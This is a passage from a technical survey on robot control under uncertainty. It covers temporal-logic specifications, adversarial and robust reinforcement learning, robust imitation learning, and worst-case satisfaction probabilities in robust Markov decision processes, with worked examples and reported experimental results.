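### Searching for a satisfying action at run time

A system can also leave the learned policy as it is and use the formula to choose among its suggestions. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, do this for small aircraft at an airfield without a control tower. Pilots there should follow a standard pattern, but recorded flights vary. The landing formula requires the aircraft to pass through three regions in order:

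$$F\big(\textit{downwind}\wedge F(\textit{base}\wedge F\,G\,\textit{final})\big).$$

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of manoeuvres and explores the promising ones further. In each simulated state $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_1\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} + c_2\,H(s,a).$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far, which here reflects how often real aircraft visited the simulated states. $P$ is the probability that the imitation policy assigns to the action, and $N$ counts visits, so the middle term favours actions that are likely under the policy but that the search has rarely tried. $H$ is the average STL margin of the simulated runs that took this action.

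Aloor and colleagues compared searches with and without the STL term on 100 random pairs of start and goal. They used two imitation policies, one from behaviour cloning and one called GoalGAIL, which learns by trying to fool a network that distinguishes its actions from the experts':

| Policy | Goal reached, without STL | Goal reached, with STL | STL score, without STL | STL score, with STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
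| Behaviour cloning | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GoalGAIL | 10% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With GoalGAIL and the STL term, take-offs succeeded in at least 80% of cases, but landings from the east succeeded in only 30%. Since all versions use tree search, the gain comes from the STL formula. Changing the formula requires no retraining, so an operator could do it between flights.

The simulation does not include wind, however. Each manoeuvre lasts 20 seconds, in which a 10-knot crosswind would move an aircraft about 100 m sideways, more than the width of a runway. The planner starts a new search from the aircraft's actual position after each manoeuvre, so it can correct for past drift, but it does not account for future drift. Aloor and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the specification will be satisfied, even without wind.

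Random disturbances would be easy to add if their probabilities were known, because the search could sample the outcome of each manoeuvre. $H$ would then estimate the expected margin, which can favour a policy that fails more often, as in the charging-pad example. Scoring each simulated run as 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise would estimate the satisfaction probability instead, but a near miss would score the same as a clear failure.

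### Combining policies for several goals

A robot can perform a long task by chaining policies for its parts. For a task with $k$ goals that can be visited in any order, Puranic trains one policy from the start to the first goal, another from there to the second, and so on. He repeats this for every order and keeps the sequence with the best margins on the soft requirements. On a grid with two goals and no slips, the chained policies visited both goals safely and quickly, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning baseline could not recover suitable rewards even from 300 demonstrations.

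When actions can slip, the chance of failure grows with each policy in the sequence. If each of two policies succeeds 81% of the time and failures are independent, the sequence succeeds 66% of the time. A shared deadline makes this worse, because a slip on the way to one goal leaves less time for the next. The second policy therefore also needs the remaining time as an input. The number of possible orders for visiting the goals also grows quickly, reaching 120 with five goals.

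A robot that follows an order chosen in advance cannot take advantage of what happens during the run. If a slip takes it close to the second goal, visiting that goal first might be better. A system that stores policies for all orders could switch between them, but it would have to compare their satisfaction probabilities given the current state and the remaining time.

### Learning the formula from imperfect runs

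All these methods assume that somebody has written a correct formula. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) instead learns the formula from demonstrations, for tasks with several stages. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) learns a state machine with probabilities rather than a formula.

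Slips make it harder to infer the requirement, because a demonstrator may violate it by accident. Suppose that 18 of 20 recorded runs avoid a marked zone and two enter it. A learner that accepts only formulas satisfied by every demonstration concludes that entering the zone is allowed. A probabilistic learner can compare two explanations. If the demonstrator wants to avoid the zone but slips into it in 10% of runs, the probability of this particular record is $0.1^2\times0.9^{18}\approx0.0015$. If the demonstrator does not care and enters it half the time, the probability is $0.5^{20}$, about a millionth. The record is therefore about 1,600 times as probable under the first explanation.

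The conclusion depends on the assumed slip rate. If the learner assumes that actions never slip, the first explanation has probability zero, no matter how many runs avoid the zone.

Demonstrations in calm conditions can also suggest a requirement that is too strict. If every recorded run happens to stay 1 m from a wall, the learner may infer that the robot must always do so. On a windy day, there may be no policy that can meet this requirement, even though passing at half a metre would be safe.

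## Training against worst-case actions and changed dynamics

If nobody knows how often or in which direction a robot's actions will go wrong, a designer can train the policy against an imaginary adversary that does as much harm as a stated limit allows. The policy's expected return against this adversary is a lower bound on its expected return under any other disturbance within the limit.

### Two models of an adversary

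Tessler and colleagues define two such limits, each controlled by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the takeover model (formally, a probabilistic action robust Markov decision process), the robot executes the policy's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's action $a'$ with probability $\alpha$. In the blending model (a noisy action robust Markov decision process), actions are continuous and the robot always executes

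$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a'.$$

They compare a takeover to a sudden push, and blending to a constant force such as extra weight. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$. A takeover can change a command of 1 to −1, but takeovers happen on only one step in ten on average. Blending affects every step, but it can lower a command of 1 only to 0.8.

In the takeover model, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The best worst-case value satisfies

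$$V^*(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*(s,a) + \alpha\min_b Q^*(s,b),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ in state $s$ and continuing under the same rules. The policy's choice appears only in one term and the adversary's only in the other. The policy can therefore pick an action with the highest $Q^*$, and randomising gains nothing.

In the blending model, the best reply to one side depends on what the other side does. Tessler and colleagues prove that randomising can help, using an example with a single state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With $\alpha=0.1$, a policy that always commands 1 earns only $0.8^2=0.64$, because the adversary replies with −1. If the policy instead commands 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward against an adversary's action $b$ is

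$$\tfrac12(0.9+0.1b)^2+\tfrac12(-0.9+0.1b)^2 = 0.81+0.01b^2,$$

which is at least 0.81. This works only because the adversary has to choose $b$ before the policy's random choice is known. Friction that always opposes the commanded motion would still reduce every command to 0.8 in size.

The takeover model is also a robust Markov decision process, a decision model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set. Each adversary policy $\pi'$ gives one model in the set:

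$$p_{\pi'}(s'\mid s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,p(s'\mid s,a) + \alpha\sum_b \pi'(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,b).$$

The rewards mix in the same way. The designer only has to supply $\alpha$, not a list of models. However, the set excludes changes that the robot's own actions could not produce, such as a gust that carries the courier from the inner row over the drop.

### The courier against an adversary

Whenever the adversary takes over on the edge row of the walkway, it steps over the drop. With $\alpha=0.1$, route A therefore stays safe with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Under random slips, the probability was about 0.60 because only 5% of moves caused a fall, which is equivalent to half of the takeovers being harmless.

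The equation for $V^*$ can also find the best policy if the value is the probability of satisfying the specification, the state includes the number of moves left, and the run ends at the goal. Working backwards from the deadline shows that the best policy guarantees a probability of about 0.57 and starts with route B. Only the first move of that route can end directly in a fall, because no single action leads from the inner row over the drop. The earlier count of two risky moves included the last one, which ends on the edge row. On the inner row, the adversary usually does most harm by sending the robot backwards. This uses up two of the robot's three spare moves, so a second takeover can make it late.

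Most adversarial training maximises the worst-case expected return instead, so adding an adversary does not fix a reward that misrepresents the requirement. With the earlier reward of 20 points for arriving minus 1 point per move, and with $\alpha=0.01$, route A has a worst-case expected return of 8.5, and no policy that starts with route B can exceed 7.9. This training would therefore choose route A, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.90, although the best policy that starts with route B guarantees 0.98.

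A designer can avoid this mismatch by giving a reward of 1 to every run that satisfies the specification and 0 to every other run, without discounting. The worst-case return then equals the worst-case satisfaction probability, but the learner gets no reward for partial progress. The experiments below use ordinary rewards, mostly for moving fast or keeping balance, so they do not measure how often a policy satisfies a specification.

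### Alternating between the policy and the adversary

If the transition probabilities are known, policy iteration solves the takeover model:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the best policy against it. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard solver will do.
2. Compute the value of each state when the two act together, and let the adversary switch to the action with the lowest value in each state.
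3. Repeat until the values stop changing.

In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new choice. Tessler and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance from the optimal value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, this guarantees a tenfold reduction within about 230 rounds at $\eta=1$ and 2,300 at $\eta=0.1$. They expect the softer version to be less sensitive to errors in the computed values. In the blending model, step 2 is harder because it requires solving a small game in every state.

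For continuous control, they train one neural network as the policy, another as the adversary and a third to estimate $Q$, so the convergence proof no longer applies. They tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and between 2 and 20 policy updates per adversary update. They trained each configuration five times and tested it on robot masses not used in training. The takeover version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending version was often competitive, but small changes in the settings could change its performance radically.

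Tessler and colleagues then used $\alpha=0.1$ on other MuJoCo tasks, with ten policy updates per adversary update for takeovers and one for blending. In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary training when random actions replaced some of the policy's actions. Both also did better without any disturbance, which they attribute to regularisation, meaning the adversary keeps the policy from fitting its training conditions too closely.

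Better exploration may partly explain the advantage of training with takeovers, which disappeared when the policy collected its training data without the adversary's interference. The blending version kept its advantage under the same change. On the inverted pendulum, where the robot balances a pole, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an $\alpha$ that suits Hopper is too large for a task in which a few bad actions can drop the pole.

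### Learning the worst case from samples

The policy iteration above requires known rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that solves the takeover model from simulated runs instead. The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every $Q$ value. The policy picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary, which takes over with probability $\alpha$, picks the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the true worst-case return of the current policy lies between the two estimates for the starting state. The gap between them therefore limits how far the policy can be from optimal.

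For $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm gets within a small $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return after a number of runs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, so allowing for takeovers does not increase the order of the number of runs. The number can still be large. For the courier, with 23 states, 5 actions and 15 moves, the expression is about 1.6 million at $\epsilon=0.5$, on a scale where the total reward is at most 15. A simpler variant that does not estimate the transition probabilities has a bound with $H^5$ in place of $H^3$, which is 225 times as large for the courier.

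One of their tests resembles the walkway. On a grid of 4 by 12 cells, the start and the goal lie in the same row with a cliff between them. The player loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns the player to the start. Liu and colleagues trained with $\alpha=0.2$ and tested with different rates of random and adversarial actions. Overall, the robust policy earned a much higher reward than one from a similar algorithm without an adversary. The robust algorithm also converged faster than an earlier robust method. However, the player can try again after a fall, while a single fall permanently violates the courier's specification.

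### Adversarial fine-tuning after offline training

To avoid actions whose outcomes the data do not show, many offline reinforcement learning algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. For example, one common algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big].$$

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) point out in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* that keeping a policy close to the recorded actions conflicts with tolerance of actuator faults. If a joint delivers only 70% of each command, the policy has to command about 1.43 times as much, and recordings of healthy robots may not contain commands that large.

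They therefore drop the penalty after offline training and continue training in simulation with perturbed actions. The perturbation multiplies each component of the action by $1+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant, a four-legged robot. An evolutionary search finds values of $\delta$ that harm the offline policy's performance before fine-tuning begins. The search does not continue as the policy changes, so it takes less computation than training a second network as the adversary, but it may miss weaknesses in the updated policy.

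The next table gives the scores without perturbation and under perturbations found by a new search. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Training | Hopper: none / searched | HalfCheetah: none / searched | Ant: none / searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
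| Offline, then random perturbations | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Offline, then searched perturbations | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning on searched perturbations gave the best result under searched perturbations in all three tasks, but on Hopper it reduced the score without perturbation from 111.1 to 84.3. The policies trained from scratch did poorly on HalfCheetah and Ant even without perturbation, probably because they had not finished learning, so their low scores are weak evidence against adversarial training from scratch.

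Each $\delta$ stays constant during a run. Ayabe and colleagues state that their framework does not directly apply to delay or saturation, which change the control problem. Multiplying a command also cannot represent a constant bias, because a command of zero stays zero.

### Demonstrations from an environment with different dynamics

In the methods so far, the recordings and the training environment have the same dynamics apart from the added disturbance. But a company may have recordings from an old robot and want to train a new one. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study this case for a form of inverse reinforcement learning that finds the most random policy whose state visits match the expert's. Let $d$ be the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences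 over next states and taking the largest total over all states and actions. They prove that the mismatch changes the learned policy's return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. Suppose the expert's robot slips on 5% of moves and the learner's never does. Then $d$ is up to 0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 9, while returns range from −10 to 10. Even a small mismatch can therefore be serious.

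Their example shows how this happens. One action leads to a good state worth 1 point per step and another to a bad state worth −1. The expert always aims for the good state but slips into the bad one in, say, 10% of runs. The learner's robot never slips. To match how often the expert visits each state, the standard method learns to choose the action that leads to the bad state in 10% of runs.

The robust version adds a takeover adversary during training. (Viano and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the learner's share of control, but here it remains the adversary's.) The algorithm repeats three steps:

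1. Compute how often the policy and the adversary together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward so that these visits move closer to the expert's.
3. Solve the game between the policy and the adversary for the new reward.

In the example, an adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ causes the 10% of bad outcomes, so the policy can always aim for the good state. When the engineer deploys the policy without the adversary, the policy performs as well as if there had been no mismatch. As with formulas learned from imperfect runs, the conclusion depends on the assumed slip rate. If the expert had chosen the bad state deliberately, the method would wrongly attribute that choice to the adversary.

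Viano and colleagues tested the method on grids where the expert's robot made random moves up to 20% of the time and the learner's up to 10%. The standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's noise was low, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. These comparisons use the best of several adversary strengths. The robust method has a looser bound than the standard one in the general theory, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the example and the experiments.

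### Training in a simulator that is wrong

A related problem arises when the expert works in the real world and the learner trains in an inaccurate simulator. In *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the learner ten demonstrations that contain states but no actions. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's state changes from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for state changes that look like the expert's. A takeover adversary interferes during training to make the policy robust.

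They tested this on five MuJoCo tasks, with the default simulation standing in for the real world. In the training simulator, they set the robot's mass or joint friction to between half and twice its default value. With a suitably small $\alpha$ (the candidates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1), the robust policies transferred better than those from the same method without an adversary.

However, Viano and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each task and mismatch by testing the trained policies in the "real" environment. The eight candidates included 0, which removes the adversary, and each setting had only three training runs. Picking the best of eight can make a method look better than it is. They report checking for this bias on an additional navigation task.

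The approach also requires the real dynamics to lie in the uncertainty set. The equivalence with robust Markov decision processes does not guarantee this for every change of mass or friction, since no action in a simulator with a heavier robot can reproduce the motion of a lighter robot at full throttle.

### Several experts in several environments

A designer who can change the simulator can cover the expected range of dynamics directly in the training environments. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called RIME. They train a separate expert for each of a few sampled environments, for example with gravity at 50% and 150% of normal, and record 50 runs from each expert. They then train a single policy in all of these environments without giving it any input that identifies the current one.

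For every combination of environment $i$ and expert $j$, a discriminator $D_{ij}(s,a)$ estimates whether action $a$ in state $s$ comes from that expert or from the policy. The policy minimises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_j \log\big(1-D_{ij}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The term inside the brackets is largest for the expert that the current action resembles least, so training discourages actions that are very unlike any expert's. A competing method, OMME, uses the same discriminators but takes the maximum outside the expectation, so it picks the least similar expert once per environment rather than for each state and action.

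Chae and colleagues trained the policies at only 50% and 150% gravity, then tested them at 21 levels across that range. The table gives the mean return at the worst level.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,332 | 4,261 | 3,712 | 3,910 |
| OMME | 1,354 | 3,869 | 3,353 | 2,715 |
| One discriminator for all experts | 959 | 1,257 | 2,998 | 2,857 |
| Behaviour cloning | 649 | 313 | −18 | 1,989 |

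Adding a third environment with normal gravity raised RIME's worst return to 4,821 on Walker2d but lowered it to 3,485 on Ant, so more environments do not always help. Interacting with several environments during training still matters. A policy that imitated experts from several environments but trained only in the normal one did better than ordinary imitation, but it still lost much of its return when gravity or mass changed.

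When both gravity and mass varied, Chae and colleagues trained on the four combinations of extreme values. Their policy's worst return on Hopper over the whole range was 2,431, compared with 1,986 for OMME. They conjecture that training on the extreme combinations would also be enough for more parameters, but the number of combinations doubles with each parameter, so ten parameters would require 1,024 experts.

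RIME also works only if a compromise between the experts is good enough. For example, no smooth policy without memory can keep deviations small in both of the systems with identical demonstrations.

### Random environments or the worst one

Domain randomisation also trains in many environments, but it draws them at random. At the start of each run, the simulator picks values for quantities such as friction and mass from a distribution, and the policy maximises its average return over the draws. Rare conditions then have little influence. Suppose a motor is healthy in 95% of training runs and weak in 5%:

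| Policy | Healthy motor | Weak motor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 99% | 40% | 96.1% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 94% | 90% | 93.8% | 90% |

With success as the reward, domain randomisation selects policy 1 and worst-case training selects policy 2. Policy 1 fails less often across many robots if the 5% is accurate, but policy 2 is safer if the designer made up the distribution.

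Ayabe and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of domain randomisation with training on searched perturbations for one type of change, because their random perturbations amount to randomising the motors' gain. Under random test perturbations, fine-tuning on random ones scored higher than fine-tuning on searched ones in all three tasks (95.8 against 89.3 on Hopper, 82.7 against 73.8 on HalfCheetah and 104.6 against 99.6 on Ant). Under searched perturbations, the order was reversed.

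Viano and colleagues (2022) describe domain randomisation and action robustness as equivalent, citing Tessler and colleagues. But Tessler and colleagues' proof concerns the worst model in the set of mixtures, not an average over physical parameters. An action adversary needs only one simulator, whereas domain randomisation can include changes that no action could imitate, such as strong gusts. Domain randomisation can also keep a parameter fixed for a whole run, which lets a policy with memory learn more about it than about an adversary that acts anew at every step.

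### Unstable training

An adversary that learns at the same time as the policy can make training unstable. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each update of the adversary changes the states and rewards that the policy encounters, so the policy may have to adapt again before it has finished adapting to the previous version. The paper notes that earlier research found such problems even in linear control tasks with a quadratic cost. Tessler and colleagues also found that giving the adversary more updates than the policy made the results worse, although in theory the order of optimisation does not matter for takeovers. The policy received fewer updates in that test, which may partly explain the result.

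UACER trains several networks to estimate $Q$ for the policy, and several more for the adversary. This reduces the influence of any one network's errors, and disagreement between the networks indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Early in training, the method treats uncertain actions optimistically to encourage exploration, and later it becomes more cautious. Wu and colleagues report that, in MuJoCo tasks with changed physical properties, UACER has better performance, stability and efficiency than earlier adversarial methods, including QARL, which gradually makes its adversary more rational.

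Other methods do not train a second policy. RobustVLA searches for the worst change to each recorded action, but the robot never visits the states the changed action would lead to. Ayabe and colleagues let the robot visit these states but compute the perturbations in advance. They also adjust the probability of a perturbation during fine-tuning, raising it when the policy's smoothed score improves and lowering it when the score drops. After 3 million steps on Hopper, this adaptive schedule scored 97.5 without perturbation and 81.5 under searched perturbations, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 when the probability rose at a constant rate. But the adaptive schedule's score without perturbation had been 100.2 after 1 million steps and 75.0 after 2 million, so part of its lead may depend on when training stopped.

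### Choosing the strength of the adversary

Stable training does not help if the adversary is unrealistically strong. Suppose a robot in a safe place can earn 20 points by making one risky move, and a fall costs 100 points. With takeover probability $\alpha$, the move has a worst-case expected value of

$$20(1-\alpha)-100\alpha = 20-120\alpha.$$

The robot therefore does not move if $\alpha$ is above one sixth. If the designer sets $\alpha=0.2$ but the real chance of a fall is 1%, the robot gives up an expected 18.8 points. A policy trained on satisfaction probability would still move if the specification requires the robot to arrive, because waiting is certain to violate it, but it might take an unnecessarily long route.

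Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer chooses only one number, $\alpha$, instead of a whole set of models. They acknowledge that, in exchange, the method cannot handle every kind of worst case. The best $\alpha$ also depends on the training procedure, so measuring how often the motors fail is not enough to determine it.

Viano and colleagues (2020) recommend an $\alpha$ of about $d/2$ if the designer has a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. On their grids, performance fell as the mismatch grew when $\alpha$ was too small, and was slightly lower when $\alpha$ was too large. To estimate $d$ for a simulator, they suggest (2022) running a safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment and comparing the transitions. But $d$ is the largest difference over all states and actions, and this comparison can miss a mismatch in states the safe policy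 never visits, such as those near the edge of a drop.

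## Guaranteeing a satisfaction probability over a set of models

Adversarial training can make a policy more tolerant of disturbances, but it does not guarantee a satisfaction probability. If a computer can search the set of possible robot models, an algorithm can calculate a probability that holds for every model in the set. The algorithm first needs the specification in a form that it can update at every step.

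### From a formula to an automaton

Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, consider a robot that must reach a charger. If it has driven through water, it must first dry off on a carpet:

$$G\,\neg\textit{unsafe}\;\wedge\;G\big(\textit{water}\Rightarrow(\neg\textit{charger}\;U\;\textit{carpet})\big)\;\wedge\;F\,\textit{charger}.$$

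An automaton with four states can track this formula. It starts in "dry" and changes state when the robot enters a marked region:

| Current state | Water | Carpet | Charger | Unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | wet | dry | done | failed |
| Wet | wet | dry | failed | failed |

"Done" and "failed" are permanent, and a run satisfies the formula if it takes the automaton to "done".

Suppose the robot starts in the water, and a single junction connects the water, the carpet and the charger. The robot has to turn towards the carpet the first time it passes the junction and towards the charger the second time. If a policy sees only the robot's position and always turns the same way, the robot either never reaches the charger or arrives wet. If the policy instead turns towards the carpet with probability $q$ and towards the charger otherwise, and there is time for only two passes, it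 succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, at most 25%. A policy that also sees the automaton state can succeed every time.

The product of the robot's model and the automaton has states $(s,z)$, where $s$ is the robot's state and $z$ the automaton's. When the robot moves to $s'$, the table determines the automaton's next state, $\delta(z,s')$, so the product needs no new probabilities. The courier's move counter works the same way. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that a memoryless policy in the product is a finite-memory policy for the original robot, because $z$ serves as the memory. To clone such a policy, an engineer can run the automaton on the recordings and give the network $z$ as an extra input.

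No finite run is enough to determine whether a formula such as $GF\,\textit{charger}$ is satisfied, so its automaton has no "done" state. For a model with known probabilities, Fu and Topcu instead look for groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula. The satisfaction probability is the probability of reaching such a group.

### The worst case at every step

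Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of possible distributions over next states when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Set $V_0(s,z)=1$ if $z$ is "done" and 0 otherwise. The value of a "done" pair stays at 1, and every other pair is updated by

$$V_{k+1}(s,z)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_k\big(s',\delta(z,s')\big).$$

$V_k$ is the highest probability of finishing within $k$ steps that any policy can guarantee. It never decreases as $k$ grows, so the designer can stop after any number of rounds and still have a valid lower bound. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) also uses this property. The takeover model from adversarial training is a special case.

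In an interval model, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. *Local-Global Interval MDPs for Efficient Motion Planning with Learnable Uncertainty* (Jiang, Zhao and Coogan) gives an example with four cells in a square. The start is next to a hazard and an empty cell, and the empty cell is next to the goal. Each action aims at a neighbouring cell. It reaches that cell with probability between 0.75 and 1, and each of the other three cells with probability between 0 and 0.2.

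To find the minimum, the adversary first gives every cell its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest values, up to their upper limits. When the robot aims from the empty cell at the goal, the adversary sends it to the goal with probability 0.75, to the hazard with probability 0.2 and to the start with probability 0.05. When the robot aims from the start at the empty cell, the adversary again puts 0.2 on the hazard and 0.05 on the start. The values $v_e$ of the empty cell and $v_s$ of the start therefore satisfy

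$$v_e = 0.75+0.05\,v_s,\qquad v_s=0.75\,v_e+0.05\,v_s,$$

which gives $v_e\approx0.781$ and $v_s\approx0.616$. The recursion approaches these numbers from below, with 0, 0.563 and 0.591 for the start in the first three rounds.

### Checking a learned policy

To check an existing policy $\pi$, the designer replaces the maximum over actions with the policy's own choices:

$$V^{\pi}_{k+1}(s,z)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s,z)\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^{\pi}_k\big(s',\delta(z,s')\big).$$

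Suppose a cloned policy wrongly aims at the hazard on 10% of its visits to the start. In the worst case, each of these moves ends in the hazard, and the guarantee falls from 0.616 to 0.55. Retraining could therefore raise the guarantee by at most 0.07. To get above 0.616, the designer would need better motors or narrower intervals.

### A different worst model in every state

The recursion takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Real uncertainty often violates this assumption.

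Suppose a path has ten exposed moves. A wind from the right can blow the robot off the left edge on five of them, and a wind from the left can blow it off the right edge on the other five. Each exposed move causes a fall with probability 0.1 if the wind blows in the harmful direction. If the wind's direction is unknown but constant, only five moves are dangerous, and the robot stays safe with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$ in either case. A rectangular model allows the wind to change direction between cells, so in the worst case all ten moves are dangerous and the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$.

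Both numbers are valid lower bounds for a constant wind, but the lower one can lead to the wrong decision. For example, a second path with seven exposed moves, all on the left, guarantees $0.9^7\approx0.48$ under either assumption. The rectangular model ranks this path higher, although the first is safer in a constant wind of unknown direction.

Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, model a vehicle whose steering response is uncertain and let an adversary pick a new value for it at every step. This is pessimistic, but a fixed unknown value would make the model partially observable, and so drastically harder to solve, because the vehicle would have to infer the value from its own motion.

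### What the algorithms can compute

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2011; conference version 2012) combined the automaton product with robust dynamic programming for LTL formulas in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their method finds a policy whose worst-case satisfaction probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. It takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as long as the calculation with known probabilities, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the time.

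Some designers only need to know whether a policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1 under every model. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that decides this without calculating the probability. The algorithm makes yes-or-no checks on the uncertainty set, such as whether some action has a positive chance of entering a given group of states under every model. The number of steps is polynomial for reaching a target and slightly more than polynomial for general LTL formulas once the product is built. In experiments, the method handled thousands of states. The answer is coarse, because it is "no" if every route has a one-in-a-billion chance of an irreversible fall, and "yes" if a robot can retry a grasp forever, even when each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time.

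Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, compute the exact probability when linear inequalities define the set, as they do for intervals. Starting from any deterministic policy in the product, their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the current policy's worst-case satisfaction probability from every state.
2. If another action has a better worst-case value in some state, switch to it and return to step 1.
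3. If no such action exists, look for a group of states with equal values in which other actions would satisfy the formula with certainty unless the run left the group. Switch to those actions and return to step 1.

Step 3 is necessary for formulas such as $GF\,\textit{charger}$. Suppose the current policy waits in the hall forever and returns to the hall whenever it is at the charger. Both places have value 0, so going from the hall to the charger offers no improvement in step 2, although a robot that kept returning to the charger would satisfy the formula.

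Step 1 also checks a learned policy exactly, in polynomial time. It treats probability as a flow that enters at the starting state. If $x_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ and $f_{s,s'}$ is the expected number of moves from $s$ to $s'$, the ratios $f_{s,s'}/x_s$ must form a distribution in the uncertainty set. Multiplying the set's inequalities by $x_s$ makes them linear in both unknowns, so a linear program can find the worst case.

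Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy, and discovering one would also solve a long-standing open problem about stochastic games. Within a two-minute limit, the new method solved inventory problems with up to about 1,200 states, whereas an older method, which converts the problem into a game, timed out at a few hundred. On a slippery grid that resembles the courier's walkway, with at most three outcomes per move, the older method was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

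Asadi and colleagues also prove that a worst-case adversary can make the same choice every time the run returns to the same product state. Letting the wind change between visits to a cell in the same automaton state therefore does not lower the worst-case satisfaction probability. The pessimism in the wind example comes from letting the wind differ between cells.

### Intervals from observed disturbances

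So far the set has been given, but engineers usually have to estimate it. If an event occurs in a share $\hat p$ of $N$ independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its true probability lies within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

of $\hat p$ with confidence $1-\beta$. Suppose the courier slips towards the drop on 500 of 10,000 test moves. At 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.014, so the slip probability is at most 0.064 and route A is safe with probability at least $0.936^{10}\approx0.52$. With 5 slips in 100 moves, the upper limit is 0.186 and the guarantee drops to 0.13. The confidence describes the procedure. If the engineer repeated it many times with new data, the interval would miss the true value in at most 5% of cases.

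A model with many intervals needs a smaller $\beta$ for each, because the chances of error add up. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to $10^{-15}$ only triples $\epsilon$.

Intervals can also shrink while the robot works. Jiang and colleagues estimate how terrain disturbs the robot with Gaussian processes, which give an error range with each prediction. During exploration, the robot avoids any action that might lead to a state from which it could not satisfy the formula even under the most favourable model. Fu and Topcu's robot also learns by exploring, but they guarantee instead that, with high probability, its final policy is close to the best one for the actual environment and the number of observations needed is polynomial in the size of the problem.

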